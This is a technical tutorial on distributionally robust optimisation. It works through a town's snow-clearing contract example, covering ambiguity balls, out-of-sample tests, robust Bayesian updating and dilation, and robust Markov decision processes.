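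C and B break even at a radius of 0.333, which corresponds to a severe-winter probability of 0.267. If that were the true probability, a twenty-winter record would contain two or fewer severe winters about 7% of the time, and a hundred-winter record would contain ten or fewer only about three times in 100,000. With twenty winters of data, the case for C over B therefore depends partly on the planners' judgement that severe winters are less common than that, whereas a hundred winters of data would nearly settle the question.

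These figures match the radii at which the robust ranking changes, because A and C rank the four winters in the same order and B's cost is constant. The two diagnostics can disagree when two options do badly in opposite circumstances. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, option X loses (0, 10) and option Y loses (10.4, 0). X has the lower nominal loss, 5 against 5.2, and the lower worst case at every ℓ1 radius up to 1, where the ball contains every distribution. The robust ranking never changes, but Y becomes better than X if the probability of the first outcome falls by just one percentage point. The stable ranking therefore doesn't indicate whether X will lose less than Y, and the planners should look for a third option that does reasonably well in both outcomes.

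## Testing whether the robust decision performs better

A robust decision has a guarantee for every distribution in the ball, but the town will face only one of them. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on *out-of-sample performance*, the loss a decision incurs on data the planners did not use to choose it.

Suppose the planners choose between A and C from a record of twenty winters drawn from ŵ. A nominal rule picks the option with the lower average cost in that record. A robust rule picks the option with the lower worst-case average cost over an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2, so it picks A only if A's average is at least 0.7 below C's. Over many such records, the nominal rule picks A about 60% of the time and the robust rule about 9%. The table gives each rule's average cost in two possible futures.

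| Future winters | Nominal rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the record | 2.44 | 2.49 |
| Severe winters twice as likely, mild ones rarer | 3.16 | 2.85 |

The robust rule costs €5,000 more on average if nothing changes and saves €31,000 if severe winters double. It is the better rule if the planners think the chance of doubling is more than one in seven. A test on randomly chosen winters from the same record would estimate only the case where nothing changes, in which the robust rule loses.

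### A fair comparison

1. Hold out data in two ways. Random splits test for sampling error, and the unrepresentative splits recommended for choosing the radius test for a shift. Use the same splits for every method, so that the differences do not come from luck in the draw.
2. Compare the robust decision with the nominal one and with a simple remedy, and tune both rivals as carefully as the radius. In prediction problems the usual remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. The town could mix ŵ with equal probabilities. A 10% mix gives (0.385, 0.295, 0.205, 0.115), under which C already beats A by 2.55 to 2.56, so a ball has to do more than move the choice from A to C to justify itself.
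3. Run a range of radii, including zero, and show the whole curve. If the test needs a single radius, choose it by validation inside the training data. Otherwise the method with a dial to turn has an unfair advantage.
4. Report the average loss, a measure of the tail such as the 90th percentile or CVaR, and the share of splits in which the robust decision did worse.

Such tests have little power when the record is short. The difference between A's and C's costs has a standard deviation of 2.07 per winter, so the town would need about 1,700 held-out winters to distinguish an average difference of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors. It can't run that test, so it has to rely on simulations like the one above, whose results depend on the futures the planners assume.

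### What a small radius buys

Suppose a firm chooses its output x before it learns the price z. Production costs x²/2, so the loss is x²/2 − zx. If the price has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, expected profit is highest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. The standard deviation of the loss is x at any output.

| Output | Fall in standard deviation | Fall in expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% |
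| 0.8 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

Small moves away from the minimum of the expected loss can reduce the standard deviation while barely raising the expected loss, because the expected loss is flat there and the standard deviation is not. A k = 2 ball makes this trade by adding √(2ρ) times the standard deviation to the expected loss. The robust output is therefore 1 − √(2ρ), which is 0.9 for a radius of ρ = 0.005.

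Gotoh and colleagues show that this holds much more widely. For a small radius, the worst-case expected cost is approximately the nominal expected cost plus a multiple of the worst-case sensitivity, which is the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the ball grows. Solving the robust problem for many radii therefore very nearly traces a frontier of decisions whose sensitivity cannot be reduced without raising the nominal expected cost. A planner can choose a point on this frontier directly instead of starting from a confidence level.

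Reducing sensitivity sometimes lowers expected profit considerably. In the paper's inventory example, a firm orders stock on the basis of 100 simulated demands, most of them small and a few very large. With a k = 2 ball of radius 0.114, sensitivity falls from 211 to 190 and expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. That is 10% less sensitivity (the paper prints 7.7%) for 22% less profit. The percentages overstate the loss, since the profit is small compared with its spread. By the small-radius approximation, the robust order has the lower worst-case cost once the radius exceeds about 0.019, which is roughly the radius at which a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.16.

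Gotoh and colleagues see a steep frontier as a reason to redesign the problem. If the firm can buy the right to return unsold goods, it receives some income when sales are poor. At an order of 44 units, this option lowers sensitivity from 186 to 178 and leaves the expected cost unchanged, provided the supplier charges no more than the expected value of the returns.

The same example supports their warning that reducing one kind of sensitivity can increase another. The nominal order is 24 units. Using a k = 2 ball of radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, while capping the density ratio lowers it to 18. The smaller order lengthens the tail of high costs, so it is more fragile than the nominal order by the k = 2 measure.

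### When robustness also lowers the average loss

People often hope that a robust decision will also do better on average when the distribution has not shifted. Whether this is possible depends on the distribution's shape.

Suppose the firm sets its output to the average of N recorded prices. Under an ℓ1 ball, the worst case moves ε/2 of probability from the highest price to the lowest, so the robust output is the average minus ε/2 times the price range. The *optimality gap*, the expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss, is half the squared distance between the output and the true mean price.

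If prices are symmetrically distributed, the recorded average is as likely to be too high as too low, whatever the range, so subtracting part of the range only adds a bias. If a few prices are very high, a sample that contains one has both a wide range and an average that is too high, so the firm subtracts most when it should. Philpott, Keehan and Anderson (2022), in *SDDP and Model Predictive Control*, state that for this ball, robustness raises the average out-of-sample cost for symmetric distributions and, if the radius is small enough, lowers it for right-skewed ones.

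The gain is easy to calculate for exponentially distributed prices, which are right-skewed.

| Recorded prices | Best ℓ1 radius | Reduction in the average optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.9% |

At twice the best radius the gain is zero, and at larger radii the robust output is worse than the plain average. With a hundred records and only four scenarios, the ℓ1 radius that covered the true distribution was 0.336, about ninety times the best radius in the last row.

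### Why the gain vanishes in large samples

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that plain optimisation on the observed frequencies is hard to beat when data are plentiful. The theorem assumes that

- the observations are independent draws from the distribution the decision will face;
- the number of decision variables stays fixed as the sample grows;
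- the decision responds smoothly to the data and to the tuning parameter, and the expected loss is smooth around its minimum;
- the tuning parameter, such as the radius, shrinks to zero.

Then, to leading order, anyone who wants a small optimality gap and dislikes variation in it should prefer the plain solution (second-order stochastic dominance).

The firm's problem shows the reason. Let m be the recorded average price, μ the true mean, and suppose some method lowers the output by a small amount λ. The optimality gap is

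½(m − μ)² + ½λ² − λ(m − μ).

The first term is the plain solution's gap, which is of order 1/n. The second is the amount the bias adds to the gap, which is always positive. The third is noise that averages zero in large samples, whatever the size of the first term, because m is then as likely to be above μ as below it. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the second and third terms are negligible. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the method makes the gap larger on average and adds some noise.

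One objection is that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can always reduce the average squared error if the penalty is well chosen. Lam replies that this gain is only of order 1/n², while the same penalty changes the gap in any one sample by an amount of order 1/n^1.5. The results for exponential prices are consistent with this, even though the range is not a smooth penalty. The gain was about 4% of the gap with twenty records and 1% with a hundred.

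Gotoh and colleagues accept that any gain in expected cost is likely to be small, but argue that expected cost is not the only objective. They add that a planner can always lower the average out-of-sample cost by considering optimistic decisions, which assume the best distribution in the ball, as well as robust ones. With left-skewed prices, for example, the firm should raise its output slightly above the recorded average. But optimistic decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model, which defeats the purpose of robustness.

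Lam limits the claim to this basic setting and says that robust methods have good uses elsewhere. The town falls outside this setting because twenty winters are a small sample, a choice between three contracts is not smooth, and the climate may shift. The theorem does rule out recommending a ball to someone with a large, representative sample as a way to lower their average loss.

### Rare groups and tail losses

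Duchi and Namkoong test the case that Lam's theorem leaves out, in which the test data differ from the training data.

In their digit experiment, a classifier learns from 60,000 images of digits, mostly handwritten, with a small share of typed ones. The images aren't labelled as handwritten or typed. The robust version uses a k = 2 ball of radius 50. This ball contains the distribution of every subgroup that makes up at least 1/101 of the data, so typed digits are just inside it when their share is 1%. The table gives error rates on typed digits, in per cent.

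| Typed share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.4 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

On handwritten digits, the error stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. With no typed digits in training, the robust classifier did worse than the ordinary classifier on typed sixes, with an error of 38.4% against 35.6%.

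Duchi and Namkoong's study of crime rates comes closest to the fair test described above. The models predicted violent crime per head from 122 attributes of 2,118 communities. They repeated the split into training and test data 50 times, varied the radius from 0.001 to 10, and compared the robust model with three kinds of penalised regression. The robust model's median error was similar or slightly higher, but its largest errors were much smaller. Increasing the radius raised the median error slowly and lowered the maximum. Because the splits were random, these results are evidence about the tail of the same population, not about distribution shift.

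A third experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. Top-five accuracy (how often the right breed was among the model's five best guesses) rose from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Protection against shifts should not improve the average, so Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the ball acted partly as ordinary regularisation. A better-tuned simple penalty might have achieved some of the same gain.

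### Classifiers that come out the same

When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, worst-case risk over a density-ratio ball ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rates. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* and asked whether it still holds in practice, where training uses a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss.

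If the classifier can take any form and the true distribution is known, robust training with the usual substitutes for the error rate gives the same predictions as the ordinary optimal classifier. For restricted models with a single numerical output, any solution of robust training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises bad mistakes more. This loss is still a substitute for the ordinary error rate, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

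Hu and colleagues trace the problem to letting the worst-case distribution reweight every record separately, so that it simply puts more weight on the ones the classifier gets wrong. They instead let only the proportions of known groups vary. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of cases in every group, and another on 5% of a majority that makes up 90% of cases and on 41% of the rest. The second has the lower average error, 8.6%, so robust optimisation with a ball over individual records always selects it. If only the group proportions can vary, and the minority's share can rise from 10% to 16%, the second classifier's worst-case error is 10.8%, and the first is better because its error stays at 10%.

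The experiments used eight datasets with 50 random splits each and gave twelve comparisons. Robust training over individual records had a higher ordinary error than plain training in all twelve, and a higher error under the worst shift in group proportions in nine. Training against group shifts lowered that worst-case error in eleven. On a dataset of letters, for instance, it reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The group method minimises this worst-case error, so the test favours it, and the result shows only that the protection carries over to held-out data.

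The digit results seem to contradict this, but the theorems do not rule them out. A model of limited form cannot fit every case, and a steeper loss can make it devote more of its capacity to the hard ones. That helps if the hard cases are correctly labelled typed digits and hurts if they are mislabelled records. A planner should therefore look at the records that receive the most weight before using a record-level ball.

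### A pension fund with uncertain scenario probabilities

Few published tests use an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball around the nominal probabilities of a short list of scenarios, as the town does. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets in Distributionally Robust Asset Liability Management* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2026) provides one. Its model chooses investments and contribution rates for a fund based on the Canada Pension Plan. Asset returns depend on four market regimes, with nominal probabilities of 0.51, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.10. The box set limits each probability to its own interval, like an ℓ∞ ball with a different radius for each scenario. The target funding ratio, assets divided by liabilities, is 1.05.

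| Model | Contribution rate | Average funding ratio in the test | Average return per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | 3.4% | 0.87 | 0.06% |
| Box set | 6.4% | 1.01 | 1.40% |
| Wasserstein set | 6.1% | 1.05 | 1.85% |

A third set, made of mixtures of four distributions, gave results between those of stochastic programming and the box set. But the printed probabilities of one of the four distributions add up to 0.86.

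The robust plans collect nearly twice as much from contributors, which explains some of their better funding but not their higher returns. Those probably come from spreading the money over more assets. The paper's index of concentration is 0.139 for the box set and 0.218 for stochastic programming. The comparison includes no model that simply limits concentration, so such a limit may produce some of the gain attributed to the ball. Ghahtarani and colleagues also use one size for each set, test on 1,000 simulated scenarios instead of later market data, and treat eleven successive periods as independent in their significance tests.

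### Signs of a badly set model

Even without enough data for a proper test, planners can check a robust model for faults.

The planners already have to examine the worst distribution when they test whether to use the worst-case criterion. They should also show it to whoever supplied the nominal distribution. With a hundred records treated as separate scenarios and an ℓ1 radius of 0.336, the worst case gives the most expensive record a probability of about 0.18, although it happened once in a hundred winters. If nobody would defend that probability, the planners should add constraints, cap the density ratio or shrink the ball.

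Another check is to run the model on invented records that differ sharply from the real one. If the decision never changes, the data have no effect on it. This happens if the town requires an ℓ1 ball that contains the true distribution with probability 95%. With twenty winters that radius is 0.75, so the worst case moves 0.375 of probability to severe winters. Even if all twenty winters had been mild, C's worst-case cost would be 2 + 0.375 × 3 = 3.13 and A's would be 3.75, so the town would sign the fixed-price contract at 3 whatever its records contained. It would need at least 26 winters, none of them hard or severe, before C's worst-case cost fell below 3.

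Finally, planners should compare the robust value with the losses on held-out data. The robust value ought to be somewhat above the held-out average, since it allows for worse conditions. If it is above every held-out loss, most of it comes from outcomes that did not occur in the test period. That can be right for the town, where ten held-out winters have a 35% chance of including no severe one. It is wrong if the excess comes from a scenario that nobody believes in, or from losses without an upper limit, which make the ℓ1 bound what Chen and colleagues call vacuous. If the robust value is below the held-out average in many splits, the ball is too small or the distribution has already shifted.

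## Using a ball around a Bayesian prior that will be updated

So far the scenarios have been kinds of winter, but they can also be hypotheses about the climate, each with its own probabilities for the four winters. Suppose the planners give probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the climate is stable, with the familiar probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it has shifted to (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The nominal distribution is now a *prior*, (0.9, 0.1), over the two hypotheses. An option's loss under a hypothesis is its expected loss if that hypothesis is true.

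| | Stable | Shifted | Nominal expected loss | Worst case, ℓ1 radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own crew | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| B: fixed price | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: retainer | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.53 | 2.545 |

If the town has to sign before learning more, the earlier formulas apply unchanged. The ball lets the probability of a shift range from 0.05 to 0.15, and A's worst case is 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.55. A has the lowest nominal loss and C the lowest worst case, because C is better than A when the probability of a shift exceeds 0.143.

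### How evidence changes the range

Now suppose a climate study appears before the town signs, and its result is nine times as likely if the climate has shifted as if it has not. Bayes' rule turns each prior in the ball into a *posterior*, the probability of a shift given that result. With two hypotheses, a higher prior always gives a higher posterior, so the planners need to update only the lowest and highest priors in the ball.

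| Evidence | Nominal probability of a shift | Range over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 9 times likelier under a shift | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| 900 times likelier under a shift | 0.990 | 0.979 to 0.994 |

Before the study, the odds of a shift range from 1/19 to 3/17, so the highest are 3.35 times the lowest. Evidence multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same however much evidence arrives. A fixed ratio of odds corresponds to a wide range of probabilities near one half and a narrow range near 0 or 1. Moderate evidence can therefore make the planners' doubt about the prior matter more, while very strong evidence makes it nearly irrelevant.

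### Computing the worst posterior expectation

With more than two hypotheses, the ends of the range are harder to find. Let dᵢ be the probability of the data under hypothesis i, and zᵢ the option's expected loss under it. After the data, the expected loss under prior w is

(Σ wᵢdᵢzᵢ) / (Σ wᵢdᵢ).

This is a ratio of two linear functions of w, so the dual-norm formula does not apply directly, and maximising it over the ball is a *linear-fractional program*. But if every prior in the ball gives the data a positive probability, the ratio exceeds a number r exactly when Σ wᵢdᵢ(zᵢ − r) is positive. That sum is linear in w, which gives a short method:

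1. Set r to the nominal posterior expected loss.
2. Compute an adjusted loss dᵢ(zᵢ − r) for each hypothesis.
3. Find the worst distribution in the ball for the adjusted losses, using the algorithms for the chosen norm.
4. Set r to the posterior expected loss under that distribution. Stop if r has not risen, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the planners add a hypothesis that winters have become milder, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). Their priors are 0.2 for milder, 0.7 for stable and 0.1 for shifted, and the study's result has relative likelihoods of 0.3, 1 and 9. Option A's expected losses, in the same order, are 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4.

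| Round | r | Adjusted loss, milder | Adjusted loss, stable | Adjusted loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.917 | −0.37 | −0.52 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 3.035 | −0.40 | −0.63 | 3.29 |

In both rounds, the worst-case prior in the ball moves 0.05 of probability from the stable hypothesis to the shifted one, so the method stops at a posterior loss of 3.035. The milder hypothesis has a lower loss than the stable one, but the study has already made it improbable, so taking prior probability from it instead would raise the posterior loss only to 3.029.

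A solver can also do the search in one step. Let s = 1/Σ wᵢdᵢ and y = sw. The problem is then to maximise Σ yᵢdᵢzᵢ subject to Σ yᵢdᵢ = 1, Σ yᵢ = s, y ≥ 0 and ‖y − sŵ‖p ≤ εs. This is a linear program for p = 1 and p = ∞, and a second-order cone program for p = 2.

For a small radius ε, the worst posterior expected loss is roughly r plus ε times the centred dual norm of dᵢ(zᵢ − r)/D, where r is the nominal posterior expected loss and D the nominal probability of the data. This dual norm is the rate at which the worst loss initially grows with ε, which statisticians call the *local sensitivity*. Here the approximation gives 3.06. The data multiply the probability of hypothesis i by dᵢ/D, which can be as large as 1/ŵᵢ, so a hypothesis with a tiny prior can have a very large effect.

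### Hypotheses with very small priors

Suppose the prior probability of a shift is 0.001 and the study's result is 900 times as likely with a shift as without one. The nominal posterior is 0.47. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.1 around the prior allows priors from 0 to 0.051, which give posteriors from 0 to 0.98. More data cannot raise the lower end, because a prior of zero stays at zero. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that updating every prior in a set yields no information when the set contains no prior information, however strong the data are.

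The upper end has a different problem because the worst prior depends on the data and can favour a hypothesis that happens to fit them. A long list of hypotheses will usually include one that fits by accident, and the ball can give it a prior probability of 0.05. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe learning and robustness as partly in conflict. If every model in the set must give the data a similar probability, the answer is robust but the data cannot change it. Relaxing that constraint makes learning possible but makes the posterior values brittle. For a town with three hypotheses, a floor under each prior probability solves the problem at the lower end, and limiting each to a multiple of its nominal value greatly reduces the problem at the upper end.

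### Evidence that widens the range whatever it is

In the study example, a result in favour of a shift widens the range, and a similarly strong result against a shift narrows it. *Dilation* is the stranger case in which the range widens whatever the evidence shows.

Suppose an almanac forecasts either a harsh or a gentle winter. The planners believe that each forecast has probability one half and is unrelated to the weather, but they are not certain, so they draw an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2 around the joint distribution of forecast and winter. Before they read the forecast, the probability of a severe winter lies between 0 and 0.2, with a nominal value of 0.1. If the forecast is "harsh", the ball allows 0.1 of probability to move from mild to severe winters within that forecast. Conditioning on the forecast divides this shift by 0.5, so the probability of a severe winter can rise to 0.1 + 0.2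 = 0.3. The same calculation applies to "gentle".

| | Worst case before reading | Worst case after "harsh" | Worst case after "gentle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: own crew | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B: fixed price | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: retainer | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The planners would sign C today, but they would sign B after reading an almanac they think worthless, whatever it forecast. They would pay up to €20,000 not to read it, much like the bettor at Ellsberg's urn who pays to avoid news about the ball.

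Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, prove that this reversal happens whenever dilation occurs. The decision-maker accepts some bet beforehand and refuses it after every possible result. Their simplest example is two tosses of fair coins whose dependence on each other is unknown. The second toss lands heads with probability exactly one half, but once the first toss is known, whatever it is, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. They also show that total variation balls dilate when two events are close enough to independent, as the forecast and the winter are.

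Constantinos Goutis replied in the published discussion of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper that dilation adds no uncertainty and only exposes existing uncertainty about the joint distribution. The almanac example fits this account, because planners who are sure that the forecast is independent of the weather can add independence as a constraint, and reading the almanac then changes nothing. Dilation is also impossible with two hypotheses and known likelihoods, because evidence moves both ends of the range in the same direction.

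A whole set can also spread out in the same way. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (2020) defines *distention* as the case where the largest total variation distance between two members of the set grows whatever the evidence is. In the almanac example, that distance grows from 0.2 to 0.4.

Other updating rules avoid dilation but have a worse flaw, which is that they can move a probability in the same direction whatever the evidence. Gong and Meng compare them on a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will be paroled. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be paroled, the guard can name either, with unknown probabilities. Updating every prior turns A's chance of 1/3 into a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. Dempster's rule, which divides the highest probability of the joint event by the highest probability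 of the evidence, gives exactly 1/2 for either name. The geometric rule uses the lowest probabilities instead and gives 0 for either name.

The last two answers both expose A to a sure loss. Under Dempster's rule, A would pay €0.64 now for a ticket worth €1 if he dies, and then, after hearing either name, €0.46 for a ticket worth €1 if he lives. He pays €1.10 in total and receives €1.

### Sets of priors in robust Bayesian analysis

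Statisticians have studied such sets for decades under the name *robust Bayesian analysis*, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger and Berliner computed the range of posterior probabilities over Huber's contamination set centred on the prior. In the two-hypothesis example, a contamination of 0.1 allows a prior on a shift between 0.09 and 0.19. After evidence nine times likelier under a shift, the posterior lies between 0.47 and 0.68. They also studied choosing one "good" prior from the set, the one that makes the observed data most probable. In the example, that prior puts 0.19 on a shift, and the data are used twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it.

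The *density-ratio class* behaves better under updating. It contains every prior for which the largest ratio wᵢ/ŵᵢ is at most k times the smallest. Capping each ratio separately, as in CVaR, gives a different set. Bayes' rule multiplies both wᵢ and ŵᵢ by dᵢ and then rescales, which leaves the quotient of any two ratios unchanged. The updated set is therefore the density-ratio class with the same k around the nominal posterior. With k = 2, a nominal prior probability of 0.1 for a shift gives a range of 0.053 to 0.18. After evidence that is nine times as likely under a shift as without one, the range becomes 0.33 to 0.67.

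Density-ratio classes do not dilate. Within them, the odds of an event range from 1/k to k times the nominal odds, before and after any evidence. The range cannot widen at both ends, because the same evidence would have to both lower and raise the nominal odds. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on an interval that treat all outcomes alike, only density-ratio classes are immune. They conclude that dilation depends on the shape of the set, not its size. The immunity ends if the planners add an independent coin toss with exactly known odds, because some event then always dilates.

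### Three ways to respond to new data

The planners can commit to a plan in advance. They choose what to sign after each possible result and compare whole plans by their worst case over the original ball. This keeps the guarantee they calculated, which is 2.8 for option C in the almanac example. They need a list of the possible results and, because the plan may look wrong once a result is in, some way to hold the town to it.

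The planners can update every prior and choose again. This follows directly from their original doubt and needs no commitment, but it allows dilation and the reversals that come with it. There is no reversal when the same prior is the worst for every plan beforehand and for every option after every result. In the two-climate example, a plan that chooses C after a result in favour of a shift and A after one against it passes this test, because a higher probability of a shift is always worse. Reversals also disappear if the planners enlarge the set until the worst case can be chosen separately after each result, a condition called rectangularity. Enlarging the set this way would raise C's worst case to 3.1 before anyone had read the almanac.

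If we draw a new ball around the posterior, the earlier formulas apply again and the almanac cannot change the decision. But a new ball of fixed radius does not reflect how the evidence changed the old one. With an ℓ1 radius of 0.1, the new ball is too narrow after the weaker study, when the prior still matters. It gives a probability of a shift between 0.45 and 0.55, while updating the original priors gives 0.32 to 0.61. After the stronger study, when the prior no longer matters, the new ball is too wide, giving 0.94 to 1 instead of 0.979 to 0.994.

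If the planners doubt only the prior, the last two responses coincide for a density-ratio class, so there is no need to choose between them. If they also doubt the likelihoods, it is reasonable to allow for error again after seeing the data, since more data will not remove that doubt.

### Ambiguity sets built from the posterior

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each doubt its own ball. One, of radius ε, surrounds the posterior. Another, of radius δ, surrounds the distribution of outcomes under each hypothesis. For small k = 2 balls, the worst case is approximately the posterior expected loss plus

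√(2ε) × (the standard deviation of the expected loss across hypotheses) + √(2δ) × (the average standard deviation of the loss within a hypothesis).

For option A and the two climates, the two standard deviations are as follows.

| Probability of a shift | Across hypotheses | Within a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 3.58 |

Errors in the probability of the climate shrink towards zero as the data identify the climate, but errors in the probabilities of winters within a given climate do not. For a contract that covers a single winter, the second kind of error costs the town six to thirty-six times as much as the first at equal radii.

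Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, instead define a single set of outcome distributions, in two versions. The first is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the *posterior predictive*, the average of the hypotheses' distributions weighted by their posterior probabilities. The worst-case expected loss over this ball can be infinite when the posterior predictive has heavy tails, as it does for a normal model with unknown mean and variance. The second contains every distribution whose posterior-weighted average divergence from the hypotheses is at most ε, and it avoids this problem for many common models.

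On a fixed list of scenarios, the second set is also a Kullback–Leibler ball. Its centre is the normalised geometric mean of the hypotheses' distributions, and its radius is ε minus an amount that grows as those distributions differ more. When the two climates are equally likely, that amount is 0.012, so the set is empty if ε is below 0.012. A planner who keeps ε fixed gets a smaller ball when the posterior is less certain, and should raise ε to compensate.

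Dellaporta and colleagues compared their sets with an earlier method that takes the worst case separately under each hypothesis and then averages over the posterior. On a newsvendor problem, their method gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of out-of-sample cost when the computation used few simulated samples. On a portfolio problem, the two methods were similarly robust, but theirs was faster.

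Other recent papers combine a posterior with an ambiguity set in different ways. *A Composite Bayesian Risk--Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) uses a posterior for the location and spread of a distribution and an ambiguity set for the rest of its shape. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) uses the data to set the radius, choosing the smallest one that meets a posterior coverage guarantee. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), the ambiguity set contracts as the posterior concentrates on the true model, and a separate Kullback–Leibler allowance covers the possibility that the true model is not among the candidates.

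### One worst prior for a whole policy

*Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the first response, commitment, to decisions made continuously while data arrive. An investor has a prior over b, the unknown average return of the shares being traded. An imaginary adversary picks one prior from a divergence ball around this prior at the start and cannot change it later. The investor chooses a policy, a rule that sets the holdings from the prices seen so far. For a fixed policy, each value of b is a scenario with its own expected loss, so the problem has the same form as signing a contract before any data arrive.

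The main analysis uses Kullback–Leibler balls and extends to the Cressie–Read family. The formula for a Cressie–Read ball then applies, with the prior replacing ŵ and the policy's expected loss under each b replacing zᵢ. For the two climates, with k = 2 and ρ = 0.02, A's worst case is 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.56 and C's is 2.548.

With this approach, the investor can no longer solve the problem backwards, one moment at a time, because the worst prior depends on the whole policy. Blanchet and colleagues instead alternate between estimating the current policy's worst case by simulation and improving the policy with the dual variable held fixed.

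They tested the method on a control problem with an unknown parameter and a deliberately wrong prior. Over 100 runs, a controller that treated its estimate of the parameter as exact fell short of the ideal by 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.0. The robust Bayesian controller fell short by 0.8 to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and did best at the smallest radius. They did not include an ordinary Bayesian controller, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the ball and how much from using a prior.

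Their test on S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024 does include one. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility.

| Method | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Ball around the prior, chosen once | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Adversary renewed at every moment | −0.22 | −0.24 |

A method that plugs in estimates without a prior scored 0.02. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.3. The ball's advantage over the ordinary Bayesian method is between one and two times that margin, and the gap between the single adversary and the renewed one is more than three times. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the renewed adversary's poor result to excessive pessimism, since it regains its full power at every moment.

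## Decisions made in sequence

A town that signs a snow-clearing contract for one winter needs one distribution. If it buys its own ploughs instead, this year's maintenance affects next year's fleet, so the planners need a rule that covers every year and every condition the fleet might be in.

This is a Markov decision process, the model of repeated decisions mentioned earlier, with the conditions of the fleet as its states. Each action in a state has a cost and its own distribution over next states, and a policy chooses an action for every state. A discount factor γ below 1 gives a cost one year later γ times the weight. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, and let ŵ(s, a) be the nominal distribution over next states after action a. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

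v(s) = the minimum over actions a of c(s, a) + γ ŵ(s, a)·v.

The future cost depends only on the next state, not on how it was reached. Planners can therefore start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, a method called value iteration. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 passes cut that error to less than a tenth of its initial size.

### A separate ball for each state and action

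The planners may doubt every one of these distributions. If they put one set around the whole collection, the errors in different states can depend on each other. For example, if they limit the total error over all states, a larger error for a good fleet leaves less possible error for a worn fleet, so the planners can no longer work out the worn fleet's future cost on its own. For general convex sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

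The usual remedy is *rectangularity*, which puts a separate ball around each ŵ(s, a). The choice of worst distribution in one ball doesn't restrict the choice in the others, so the inner search splits into one small problem per state and action. Clavier and colleagues trace this approach to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Value iteration still converges at rate γ, and some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

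Each small problem is the single-period problem from earlier, with the values v in place of the losses. The dual-norm formula therefore gives the robust update:

v(s) = the minimum over a of c(s, a) + γ (ŵ(s, a)·v + ε(s, a) × the centred dual norm of v).

Kumar and colleagues maximise rewards, so they subtract the term γ × radius × centred dual norm. If the cost is known only to within α, the worst case adds α.

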